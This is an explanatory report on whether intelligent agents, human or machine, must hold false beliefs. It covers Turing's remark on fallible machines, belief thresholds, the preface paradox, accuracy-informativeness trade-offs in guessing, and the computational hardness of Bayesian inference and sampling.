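# Accuracy, exploration and the role of false beliefs in intelligent agents

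## What a false belief is, and the claim that intelligence cannot avoid them

A false belief is a belief in something that is not true. Logicians, statisticians, psychologists and computer scientists have argued for versions of the claim that intelligent agents cannot avoid having some false beliefs, though they have not always meant the same thing by it. The claim conflicts with the natural view that false beliefs are simply failures, and that a perfect reasoner would have none. An agent (a person, an animal or a computer program that acts on its beliefs about the world) has to form opinions before it has all the evidence. It also has limited time to think, and it learns partly by trying things that may not work.

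The mathematician Alan Turing made an early version of this claim about machines. Near the end of a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was then designing, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The Turing Digital Archive dates the typescript to 20 February 1947.

### What Turing was answering

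Turing made the remark in reply to an objection. Work by Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing in the 1930s had shown that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable or unprovable. A machine that attempts this and never errs must give no answer for some formulas. The objection is that a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and eventually settle any formula he was given, so the machine lacks something the mathematician has.

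Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine, which could be set up to give an occasional wrong answer where it would otherwise give none. He pointed out that mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and that people overlook this and give them another chance, but would probably not do the same for a machine. The theorems restrict a machine that must never be wrong, but leave open how much intelligence a machine can show if it is allowed to make mistakes.

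Turing's report of the next year, *Intelligent Machinery*, illustrates this with a story about the young Gauss. In the story, Gauss had to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54, and wrote down 483 at once, presumably because he saw that the terms rise by equal steps and used the formula for such sums. Now suppose the teacher sets five sums of this kind and then a sixth, 23 + 34 + 45 and so on up to 199, in which the ninth term is 112 instead of the 111 that equal steps would give. Gauss might miss the odd term, use the formula again, and get 1,887 instead of 1,888. Less intelligent children, adding the terms one by one, would be less likely to make that particular mistake.

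The objection came up again in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where Turing (1950) pointed out that the theorems establish limits for any particular machine, but that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. Questions that one machine cannot answer may also be within the reach of another. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) describes the same gap in the critics' reasoning, a step from "there are things machines cannot do" to "humans can do things that machines cannot" that does not follow.

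Turing's 1947 remark does not follow from the theorem alone. The theorem rules out a machine that answers every question of the relevant kind correctly, but not one that stays silent whenever it has no proof and so never errs. The remark also requires the premise that an intelligent machine must venture an answer when it cannot be sure of one. The objector had granted something like this by counting the machine's silence against it, but the premise is not part of the mathematics, and Turing himself wrote only that the theorems say "almost exactly" what he had said. He also did not think that error was a mark of intelligence. In a 1951 talk he imagined a machine that sooner or later makes every possible statement, true and false about equally often, and called its verdicts worthless. He expected an intelligent machine to make true statements more often than that, but still to make some mistakes.

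*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* objects that allowing a machine to make mistakes does not let it solve more problems. A probabilistic Turing machine, an idealised computer whose output is correct only with some probability, can sometimes compute faster than an ordinary one, but it still cannot solve the problems that no ordinary machine can solve. This is correct, and it would refute a claim that fallible machines can decide what infallible ones cannot. Turing's reply makes only the weaker claim that a machine does not have to overcome the theorems to match mathematicians if they make mistakes too. Jack Copeland, in his commentary on Turing's papers, adds that a machine that learns new methods in effect becomes a different machine, so the old machine's limits no longer apply to it, although the new one has its own limits.

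A more recent paper, *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico et al., 2024), shows that having to answer every question can force a program into error, even on problems that a machine can solve. Suppose, for example, that a patient needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest total time from two treatments, which deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second. The answer is to use only the faster treatment, for two seconds. Other rates give other problems of the same type, and a rate can be described in many ways, such as by a fraction, in words, or by a short program that computes the number to any precision. If each problem comes in one fixed wording, some program answers all of them correctly. But a program that must accept every wording and always answer will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. The difficulty arises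 when the two rates are equal. Any division of the time is then correct, but no finite number of digits can establish that two computed numbers are exactly equal.

A program can fail infinitely often without failing often. Anyone who has the program can write down a trillion sentences on which it fails, each at most about 3,300 symbols longer than the program, but because these sentences are made to defeat it, we can't infer from them how often it errs on ordinary questions. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that another program can take any wording of a problem, together with a time limit, and return either a correct answer with a correct explanation or the words "I don't know". For every problem in the collection that has a single solution, a long enough time limit produces the answer. The impossibility therefore holds only for a program that has to answer every time. Declining to answer,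 or to form a belief, is called abstention, and anyone who claims that error is necessary has to explain why the agent could not have abstained.

### Beliefs, credences and accuracy

Turing was writing about answers rather than beliefs, and the two can differ. He described a machine that would get sums wrong on purpose so that an interrogator could not tell it from a human by its accuracy. The machine would give false answers while presumably having the right ones. Asking whether an agent must have false beliefs therefore requires a definition of belief.

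In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett deliberately define belief broadly, as a working state of an organism by which it endorses some state of affairs as actual. This report uses the term "outright belief" and applies it to artificial agents too. An agent believes a proposition outright when it takes the proposition as true and reasons from it, without keeping track of how probable it is. If the proposition is untrue, the belief is false.

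A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a credence of 0.7 has not endorsed "it will rain" or "it will stay dry", so the credence is neither true nor false. It can still be more or less accurate, meaning closer to or further from the truth. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the credence and 1 if the proposition is true, or 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.7 in rain scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not.

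Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on seven of them. Her average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A colleague who said rain was certain on all ten days would score 0 on the seven rainy days and 1 on the three dry days. His average would be 0.30, which is worse than hers even though he was exactly right on seven days.

The forecaster is also well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated agent holds at 80% confidence are true. Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who says 70% every morning, whatever the sky looks like, is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who could tell in advance which days would be wet would also be calibrated, but would have a perfect Brier score of 0.

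The forecaster thought rain was likely on the three days that stayed dry. Her credence on those days was inaccurate, but she made no mistake in arriving at it, and she held no false belief. She would have held one only if she had taken it as settled that it would rain. So uncertainty about the world does not by itself force anyone into false belief. Anyone who claims that intelligence cannot avoid false beliefs must also explain why an agent would move from a credence to an outright belief, or why it could not compute the right credence.

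One possible reason that intelligence cannot avoid false beliefs is that every agent is bounded, meaning it has limited time, memory, data or computing power. Some of these limits are physical. McKay and Dennett observe that nobody can form beliefs instantly, and that no finite brain could store a separate belief about each prime number. More memory helps with physical limits, but the logical limits in Gödel's and Turing's theorems hold even for an idealised computer with infinite storage.

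Learning might also make false beliefs unavoidable. An agent exploits when it chooses what now looks best, and explores when it chooses something in order to learn. Turing's mathematician exploits when he uses a method of proof that has worked before, and explores when he tries an unfamiliar one. Turing thought the danger of mistakes an "unavoidable corollary" of the power to hit on new methods. He supported this with the observation that the most reliable mathematicians seldom find really new methods, but he gave no proof. His observation also doesn't show that exploring requires false beliefs, since a person can try a method without believing that it will work.

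### Three readings of "necessary"

The claim that false beliefs are necessary can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

On what may be called the by-product reading, the agent's limits make some false beliefs unavoidable, even if it makes the best use of its evidence and time. Suppose a woman buys a used car whose seller has falsified the mileage. She believes the figure on the dial because it matches the papers. McKay and Dennett consider such errors inevitable even for a very fast Bayesian, a reasoner who uses Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, to revise beliefs in light of new evidence. Strictly, though, the lie only forces such a reasoner to have an inaccurate credence, or degree of belief. If the buyer is 95% confident in the figure and keeps in mind the 5% chance that it is wrong, the seller has misled her without giving her a false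 belief.

On the cost reading, the agent could have avoided the error, but doing so would have taken more effort than it was worth. A pocket calculator may show 9.999999 when a user divides 10 by 3 and then multiplies by 3. Its designers know about the rounding and accept it. A shopper who rounds every price in her head, and so believes that the basket comes to £40 when it comes to £40.60, also accepts a small error to save effort. So did Gauss, who could have checked every term. Herbert Simon's work in economics on bounded rationality develops this reading. So does the later idea of resource rationality, on which a rational agent uses the method with the best expected results after subtracting the time and effort of computing. Whether an error is worth accepting depends on where the method is used. Dennett, in a passage that McKay and Dennett reprint, warns that the calculator's small error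 can be very destructive inside a larger system, where no human user is there to notice and correct it.

On the usefulness reading, a false belief helps because it is false. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night, so that its owner believes it is later than it is and gets up in time. Many people set an ordinary clock ahead for the same purpose. As McKay and Dennett explain, the trick stops working once the owner works out what the clock does and allows for the ten minutes.

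A tolerated error can look like a useful one. Some car mirrors make objects look further away than they are, and drivers accept the distortion because it comes with a wider field of view. A mirror with the same field of view and no distortion would be better. An error that helps only by luck is not useful in the relevant sense either. A man who wrongly thinks his flight leaves an hour later than it does, misses it, and so escapes a crash has benefited from a false belief, but regularly misremembering departure times would do him no good. McKay and Dennett require the benefit to be systematic, and they argue that one family of human beliefs, people's overly favourable views of themselves, meets that standard.

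### Malfunction and error in normal working

All three readings concern agents that are working properly. False beliefs caused by a malfunction have no bearing on whether intelligence requires error. For example, a patient with a rare delusion takes his own reflection for a stranger who follows him around. In the cases McKay and Dennett describe, the delusion came with dementia.

Whether an error is a malfunction or a limitation depends on what the maker intended and promised, not on the size of the error. An expensive watch that loses ten seconds a day is malfunctioning if its maker promised better, while a cheap one that loses a minute a day is working properly if its warranty allows for that. Likewise, a program built on Newton's physics is malfunctioning if a glitch makes it get a falling apple wrong. The same program can run perfectly and still get the mass of an apple moving near the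 speed of light wrong. If the designer chose Newton's physics because it was cheaper and told the users so, this second error is a limitation. If the designer promised correct answers to every problem in physics, McKay and Dennett class the same error as a malfunction.

Turing similarly distinguished "errors of functioning", which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine that is working properly outputs a false proposition. His example was a machine that reasons by induction, from observed cases to a general rule. We should expect this method to go wrong sometimes, just as most English children, on the evidence available to them, decide that everybody speaks English.

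Living things have no maker who could say how they are meant to work, so McKay and Dennett follow the philosopher Ruth Millikan and judge by evolutionary history. An organ works normally if it does what it did when natural selection favoured it. Short sight is a defect of the eye, but seeing a straight stick as bent where it enters the water is not, because healthy eyes do this too. McKay and Dennett admit that the boundary between defects and normal errors is blurred, and that nobody can say exactly how tired a person must be before a slip of judgement counts as a breakdown.

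With malfunctions set aside, each remaining source of false belief may fit one of the three readings or none, and each reading needs its own kind of evidence. The by-product reading requires an argument that no agent under the same limits could have avoided the error, even one free to abstain or to hold only credences. The cost reading requires comparing the harm the error does with the resources needed to prevent it. The usefulness reading faces the hardest test, because it requires showing that the agent would do worse if the belief were corrected without using any of the agent's resources and everything else stayed the same.

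## Taking a proposition as true when it is only probable

Anyone who regularly takes propositions as true when they are only probable will sometimes be wrong. The philosopher William James gave an early account of why the risk might still be worth taking.

### James's two aims

The mathematician William Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. In *The Will to Believe*, James (1896) replied that people who want knowledge have two separate aims, to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. These aims conflict, because someone who believes nothing makes no errors but has no true beliefs, and someone who believed everything would hold every truth along with every falsehood. Rejecting a falsehood also doesn't by itself give a person a true belief, since they may then accept a different falsehood or nothing at all.

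James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. He thought that temperament determines how much a person fears error compared with missing a truth. He also thought that even careful people are certain to make some errors, because no infallible mark distinguishes true beliefs from false ones. He exempted only one truth from doubt, that present consciousness exists, so if he was right, a person who waits for certainty will believe almost nothing.

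James thought that on most scientific questions nobody loses anything by waiting, so it is wise to suspend judgement. A judge, by contrast, has to decide the case on the best evidence available at the time. James also made an exception for scientific discovery, where he thought the most useful investigator is eager for one side to be right but equally nervous about being deceived.

### How probable is probable enough

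James's two aims can be turned into a rule by giving each a number, as Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, does. Suppose that a true belief earns R points, a false belief costs W points, and having no belief on the matter earns 0. If a proposition has probability p, believing it earns on average

p × R − (1 − p) × W.

The expected score from believing a proposition is positive when its probability p is greater than W/(R + W), so the agent should believe it only above that threshold. With R = 1 and W = 4, the threshold is 0.8. Believing a proposition with probability 0.9 then scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average, while believing one with probability 0.7 scores 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. Easwaran assumes that W is at least as large as R. Otherwise an agent could gain points by believing both a proposition and its negation, since one of the two is always true.

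Clifford's position corresponds to a penalty so large that an agent should believe only what is certain. Any smaller penalty puts the threshold below 1, and an agent that believes everything above such a threshold should expect some false beliefs. If it holds 100 independent beliefs, each with a probability of 0.95, it should expect five to be false, and the chance that all of them are true is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With R = 1 and W = 4, holding all 100 still earns the agent 75 points on average (95 for the true beliefs minus 20 for the false ones), while abstaining on all of them would earn nothing.

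A larger penalty reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The table shows the results for R = 1 and 100 independent beliefs, each with a probability just above the threshold.

| Cost of a false belief (W) | Threshold | False beliefs to expect | Chance that all 100 are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 20 | about 1 in 5 billion |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 5 | about 0.6% |
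| 99 | 0.99 | 1 | about 37% |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.1 | about 90% |

Even in the last row, an agent with 10,000 such beliefs should expect ten of them to be false. But a stricter threshold also excludes true beliefs. An agent that raises its threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 must give up every belief that has a probability of 0.95, and 95% of those are true.

Whether beliefs are independent affects the chance of having no errors, but not the expected number of errors. If someone takes 100 beliefs from one map, which has a 95% chance of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong, there is a 95% chance that all 100 are true. So a threshold below 1 makes false beliefs likely for an agent with many independent beliefs, but does not guarantee them.

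The agent could have avoided each of these errors by abstaining, so they fit the cost reading best, although here avoiding them means losing true beliefs rather than spending extra time or effort. How many errors are worth tolerating depends on R and W, which the formula does not fix. An examiner who deducts marks for wrong answers sets them explicitly, and some researchers want to score language models in the same way. For human beliefs, Easwaran doubts that temperament fully explains the values of R and W, but leaves the question open.

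Dorst (2019), in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, derives the same threshold and credits Easwaran with the first proof. Dorst argues that R and W vary with the proposition and with the question someone is trying to answer. One objection is that if the threshold can move freely, it is compatible with any beliefs. Dorst accepts that the rule alone does little to constrain beliefs, and relies on an account of how questions change the value of being right. For example, a physicist who wants to know about black holes gains little from being right about waste disposal units.

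### The preface paradox

An agent that follows the threshold rule can sometimes be sure that it has a false belief. Suppose a lottery has 1,001 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a probability of about 0.999 of losing, so an agent with a threshold of 0.99 believes of every ticket that it will lose. Exactly one of those 1,001 beliefs is false. Many philosophers reply that nobody should believe that a given ticket will lose, only that it very likely will. Dorst disagrees, partly because people who hear the odds naturally say they think a given ticket will lose.

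*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a case that involves no lottery. A writer believes every statement in her new book, having checked each one. But readers found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she also believes, and writes in the preface, that this one must contain mistakes too. Her beliefs cannot all be true, because if every statement in the book is true, the preface is wrong. Yet she seems entirely reasonable, and it would be arrogant of her to claim that the book has no errors.

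Makinson's tentative answer was that each of the writer's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He admitted that this is unwelcome, because she must change some of her beliefs to make the set rational and has no grounds for giving up any one in particular. He returned to the subject in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) and drew the lesson that joining uncertain conclusions into one is unreliable.

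The threshold rule explains why the writer seems reasonable. If the book makes 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that at least one is false is about 99.4%. With a threshold of 0.8, she should believe each claim and the preface, but she should not believe that all 100 claims are true, which has a probability of only 0.6%.

Easwaran goes further and argues that inconsistent beliefs can be the best an agent can have, judged only by truth and falsity. Suppose one of three equally likely suspects, Ann, Bob and Carl, committed a crime alone. A cautious detective believes only that one of the three did it. A bolder one also believes that Ann didn't do it, that Bob didn't do it and that Carl didn't do it. Let R be 1 and W be 1.5, which puts the threshold at 0.6, below the two-thirds probability that any given suspect is innocent. The cautious detective scores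 1. The bolder detective has three true beliefs and one false one, so she scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and does better whoever is guilty, even though she knows her beliefs contradict one another.

A detective who settled on Ann and believed everything that followed would score higher if he was right and lower if he was wrong. Easwaran proves that no other set of beliefs scores at least as well as the bolder detective's in every case and better in at least one. His standard still rules out believing both a proposition and its negation, and it requires the agent to accept whatever follows from any single belief, but not what follows only from several beliefs together. This matters because a conclusion that needs 14 independent premises to be true, each with a probability of 0.95, is more likely to be false than true.

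### Accuracy against informativeness

So far every true belief has counted the same, however informative it is. Someone who predicts only that some country will win the World Cup is certain to be right but gives no information about which one. In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), the philosopher Isaac Levi treated the choice of an answer as a gamble in which the agent accepts some risk of error to gain information. Unlike Easwaran and Dorst, he also required the agent's beliefs to be consistent and to include everything that follows from them.

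An example in *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) illustrates the gamble. Latif has offers from four law schools, and past figures suggest a 38% chance that he will choose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% New York University. Under a simple scoring rule in the spirit of Levi's, an answer earns 1 point if it is true and loses a fixed amount for each school it leaves open. If that amount is 0.25, "Yale" earns 0.38 − 0.25 = 0.13 on average, "Yale or Harvard" earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, and adding Stanford lowers the average to 0.13, so "Yale or Harvard" is the best answer. If the amount is 0.35, the best answer is "Yale", even though it has a 62% chance of being wrong.

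Dorst and Mandelkern's formula also balances accuracy against informativeness, and they use it to explain which guesses people find natural. "Yale" seems a good guess although it is probably false. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" seems odd because it leaves out Harvard while keeping two less likely schools, even though it is slightly more probable (70%) than "Yale or Harvard" (68%). Skipper (2023), in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts the trade-off but argues that their formula gets some cases wrong.

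*Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes an experiment in which Tadeg Quillien, Neil Bramley and Chris Lucas tested the idea by showing people boxes of coloured balls and asking what colour a random draw would produce. People could name as many colours as they liked. When the box held three balls of each of four colours, almost everyone named all four. When it held nine of one colour and one of each of the others, most people named only the common one. Dorst and Mandelkern's model fitted the answers fairly well. But for a box with five balls of one colour, three of each of two others and one of the fourth, it predicted that most people would name two colours, and they mostly named one or three. The experimenters had predicted this from a different theory, on which a guess is a compressed description of all the probabilities. On that theory, naming two colours would wrongly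 suggest that one of the equally common colours was more likely than the other.

The trade-off may also explain a well-known finding about confidence. Psychologists ask people for a range that they are 90% confident contains some unknown number, such as the population of the United Kingdom. These ranges usually contain the true value only 40–60% of the time, and many researchers conclude that people are badly overconfident. Dorst and Mandelkern argue in an essay that people instead ignore the unfamiliar instruction about 90% and give ranges narrow enough to be useful. For example, "between 60 and 80 million" is more informative than "between 50 and 100 million".

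They cite three kinds of evidence from other researchers' experiments:

- People give ranges of about the same width whatever level of confidence the experimenter asks for. In one study the widths at 75% and 99% were statistically indistinguishable.
- In another study people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many contained the true value. The average estimate was six, not nine.
- The way of asking matters. When people gave 80% ranges directly, the ranges contained the true value 39% of the time. When they gave the lower and upper limits in answer to separate questions, the figure rose to 57%.

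Dorst and Mandelkern argue that separate questions help because a lower limit of 60 million is no more informative than one of 50 million, so people have no reason to narrow the range. But 57% is still well short of 80%, and something else, perhaps ordinary overconfidence, would have to explain the gap. In their simulation, agents with perfectly calibrated probabilities produced ranges that were much too narrow once they valued informativeness. This shows that the trade-off could cause the pattern, but not that it does so in people.

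A reader of the essay objected that people are irrational if they give narrow ranges when they understand the instruction and would be paid for following it. Dorst replied that most of the studies don't reward people for giving honest ranges, and that it is hard to design a payment that would. If an experimenter paid people for getting exactly nine ranges out of ten right, people could earn the money by giving nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is obviously wrong.

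A person who gives a range and thinks it has a six in ten chance of being right is guessing, and has not taken the range as settled. Dorst would call some such guesses beliefs, because he argues that believing something is just being confident enough of it for the purpose at hand. But the people in these studies need not reason from their guesses as if they were true, so a wrong range alone is not evidence that they hold a false outright belief.

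### Could an agent have only credences?

The threshold rule determines when an agent should believe something outright, but an agent might do without outright beliefs. In Easwaran's version of the preface paradox, some Bayesian colleagues advise the writer to do this, and instead have a credence of 0.95 in each of her 100 claims and 0.994 that at least one is wrong. These credences are consistent with each other and, like the rain forecaster's, can be inaccurate but not false, so the paradox disappears. If five claims are wrong, her average Brier score is 0.0475.

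Easwaran doubts that this describes people, because it is unclear what a credence is, human minds probably don't contain infinitely precise numbers, and real people often break the laws of probability. He treats beliefs as basic and credences as a convenient mathematical summary of them. His doubts are about human psychology, though, and he accepts that we would have more reason to take the numbers seriously if our minds consisted of sentences with probabilities attached, which a computer program can store.

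A more general objection is that an agent with limited time cannot reason with credences alone. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder treat beliefs as premises that people reason from, and Julia Staffel has examined how such beliefs simplify reasoning by letting people ignore small chances of error. Suppose a traveller's plans depend on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a bridge is open. She would have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations to consider. If she takes ten of the facts as settled, only 1,024 remain. But if those ten assumptions are independent and each has a 0.99 probability of being true, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is false.

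Dorst answers that reasoning is simplified by certainty, a credence of 1, and not by belief in the ordinary sense of being fairly confident. What people are certain of, he says, can change with the context. He also argues that philosophers can describe imperfect reasoners with collections of credences, without adding beliefs as a separate state. He may well be right about what beliefs are, but the risk of error remains. If the traveller rounds her credence that the bridge is open up from 0.99 to 1 and stops allowing for the alternative, she has taken it as true and is reasoning from it. If the bridge is closed, she has a false belief by the definition used here.

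Still, the traveller can plan as if the bridge were open, keep a note that she is only 99% sure, and go back to the note if being wrong would have serious consequences. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means using a proposition as a working assumption without believing it. Keeping such notes is easy, because she has only 20 numbers to store, and the difficulty lay in working through the million combinations. The argument from simplicity therefore shows that a bounded agent has to ignore some possibilities while it reasons, but not that it has to believe they are false. An agent that keeps no such notes, as people often don't, will have outright beliefs, some of which will probably be false.

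An agent that keeps track of probabilities can still treat a merely probable proposition as certain when it learns something new. The standard Bayesian rule for learning gives new evidence a credence of 1, so an agent that misreads a thermometer and applies the rule becomes certain of a falsehood. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a version of the rule for uncertain evidence. An agent that uses it can avoid the false certainty, but has to judge how far to trust the thermometer each time.

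## Errors from limited computation and limited data

An agent that holds only credences avoids false outright beliefs, but it still has to work out what its credences should be. This takes computation, because the agent has to compare many possible explanations of what it has observed. It also takes data, because a few observations can favor a false explanation.

### Too many hypotheses

To apply Bayes' theorem, an agent multiplies its earlier credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The new credences are the posterior probabilities, or the posterior for short. With two or three hypotheses, a person can do this on paper.

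The list of hypotheses is usually much longer. A researcher may want to know which of several factors cause which others, assuming there are no causal loops. Two factors, such as stress and poor sleep, allow three causal structures, because stress may cause poor sleep, poor sleep may cause stress, or neither may cause the other. Three factors allow 25 structures, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281. Six allow more than 3 million, as Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?*. Ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need more than 130 years.

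Knowing the causal structure reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each variable that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. A network for a car might include the battery, the fuel, the starter motor and the headlights. Inference means calculating the probabilities of some variables from the observed values of others, such as the probability of a flat battery when the car won't start and the lights are dim. The direct method adds up the probabilities of every combination that fits the observations, and 30 yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations.

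### Why inference is hard

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Checking every combination is not efficient, because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the work. Many networks allow shortcuts, but in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. An efficient method for every network would therefore give efficient methods for all problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Complexity theorists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

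As Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, the proof works by encoding a known hard problem as a network. For example, a host might have to seat 40 guests at two tables while meeting a long list of conditions, such as "either Dana sits at the first table, or Eli or Farah sits at the second". Deciding whether any seating plan meets every condition is a standard hard problem. In the corresponding network, a separate fair coin flip assigns each guest to a table, and a final variable is true exactly when the plan meets all the conditions. The probability that this variable is true is the number of acceptable plans divided by 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). It is above zero only if an acceptable plan exists, so anyone who could calculate it could determine whether there is one.

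This proof depends on the difference between zero and one in a trillion, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby's *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993) shows that even a rough answer is hard to compute. Suppose the host could estimate, to within 0.4, the probability that Dana is at the first table given that the plan meets every condition. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is at least 0.1, so if there are any acceptable plans, at least one puts Dana at the first table. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 0.9, so at least one acceptable plan puts her at the second. The host seats Dana accordingly and asks the same question about the next guest. After 40 rough answers he has a complete plan, which he can check.

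These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every network if the assumption is right, but the networks an agent meets in practice may still be easy. For instance, *Average-Case Analysis of a Search Algorithm for Estimating Prior and Posterior Probabilities* (1993) describes a method suited to machines that work most of the time, where a few unlikely faults account for nearly all failures. The method can stop at any point and give an estimate with a limit on its error.

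Inference also gets easier when probabilities stay away from zero, as Dagum and Luby (1997) proved in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*. Their condition uses the ratio between the highest and lowest probability that a variable's value can have as its direct causes vary. For an alarm that rings with probability 0.9 during a burglary and 0.001 otherwise, the ratio is 900. Approximation is efficient if the largest such ratio doesn't grow too fast as networks get bigger. In the seating network, the final variable has a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the ratio is infinite. Huggins concludes that nearly certain relationships make inference hard, and that inference is manageable when the variables are really random. The result therefore helps with noisy causes such as weather or disease, but not with strict rules such as those of arithmetic or chess.

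Some cognitive scientists accept that exact inference is too hard for a brain and propose that people approximate it. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue that this is not enough by itself. For example, finding the most probable combination of causes for a set of observations is NP-hard, and so is finding any combination whose probability exceeds some fixed level, whatever the level. They accept that approximate methods often run fast and do well, but only on certain kinds of problem, such as networks that break up into small pieces with few connections between them. On this view, approximation is feasible only because the problems are restricted to easy ones, so anyone who claims that people approximate Bayesian inference has to say which restriction holds.

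If the usual assumption is right, any agent with limited time will have credences far from what its evidence supports on some problems. This error is a by-product, since no agent under the same limits could avoid it on every problem. But an error in credence doesn't have to involve a false belief. The host who has found no acceptable plan can say he doesn't know whether one exists, and he then believes nothing false.

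### Deciding from a few samples

Sampling is a common way to approximate inference. The agent draws a few hypotheses at random, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability, and decides as if no others existed. One way to draw them is to start with any hypothesis and repeatedly consider small random changes, accepting a change more readily when it leads to a more probable hypothesis. Statisticians typically use hundreds or thousands of samples, but people often act as if they had used one or two.

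Vul and colleagues asked how many samples an agent should take if each one costs time. In their simplest model an agent chooses between two options, such as reaching the airport by the bridge or by the tunnel. If the posterior probability that the better-looking option is right is p, an agent that does the full calculation always picks that option and is right with probability p. An agent that draws samples picks whichever option wins in most of them. If it picks the better-looking option with probability q, it is right with probability

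q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.7, so full inference is right 70% of the time. With one sample, q is also 0.7, and the agent is right with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 58%. With three samples, the majority favours the better-looking option with probability 0.784, and the agent is right 61% of the time.

More samples improve each decision but leave time for fewer decisions. The table is for an agent that works for an hour and takes 10 seconds to carry out each decision.

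| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Right answers, if a sample takes 1 second | Right answers, if a sample takes 0.25 seconds | Right minus wrong answers, if a sample takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 190 | 204 | 52 |
| 3 | 61% | 170 | 205 | 63 |
| 5 | 63% | 152 | 203 | 65 |
| 7 | 65% | 138 | 199 | 63 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, taking one sample is better than taking three when a sample takes more than about 3% of the time an action takes, and better than guessing when it takes less than 16%. Full inference would have to take less than about 3.3 seconds per decision to do better than one sample at one second.

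The last column shows that the best number of samples depends on the penalty for a mistake. When each wrong answer cancels a right one, the best number rises from one to five if each sample takes one second. If a wrong answer loses more than about 1.4 times the points a right one gains, an agent that takes one sample loses points on average and should not answer. An agent that did the full calculation could still gain points on average until the penalty reached about 2.3 times the gain.

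Vul and colleagues obtained similar results when they treated every value of p as equally likely. Full inference is then right 75% of the time, one sample 67% and the majority of three 70%, so the first sample provides most of the improvement over guessing. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, drawing one sample is best if the agent could draw fewer than about ten in the time an action takes. With up to 32 options and very quick samples, the best number in their calculations rose as high as 75. Methods that stop early once the samples agree used about the same number of samples on average.

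They also considered decisions where being close counts, and compared them to throwing crumpled paper into a bin. Careful aim helps from across the room, but not from the top of the Empire State Building, where success is a matter of luck, or from an inch above the bin, where nobody could miss. Similarly, extra samples are worth taking only when the decision is moderately hard and thinking takes little time or effort.

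There is some evidence that people decide like this. In a 1994 experiment, people learned from examples to sort objects into two categories, then classified seven test objects. Vul and colleagues report that Noah Goodman and others later reanalysed the answers of more than 100 participants. On average, the answers closely matched a Bayesian calculation that weighed every possible rule. But each person seemed to have settled on one rule, or a few, and applied it to all seven objects, rather than weighing every rule and making occasional slips. The more probable a rule was, the more people used it.

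If that is right, some people settled on a rule that was less probable than another they could have found, and used it consistently. This looks more like an outright belief than a driver's quick guess about traffic does. The answers don't show whether people believed their rules, though, because a person who adopts a rule for the time being gives the same answers as one who believes it. People may also have ended up with different rules because they noticed different features or remembered different examples, rather than because they were sampling.

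Vul and colleagues also compared 25 studies in which people repeatedly predicted which of two options would pay off. In studies where more money depended on choosing well, people behaved as if they had drawn more samples, with a correlation of 0.61. The studies differed in many other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that higher stakes lead people to draw more samples.

Kwisthout and colleagues' objection applies to the model's assumption that an agent can draw a sample from the right distribution with a fixed amount of computation. A single sample from the host's posterior, given that the plan meets every condition, would be an acceptable seating plan, but he can't find one. An agent may therefore need only one sample and still be unable to draw it.

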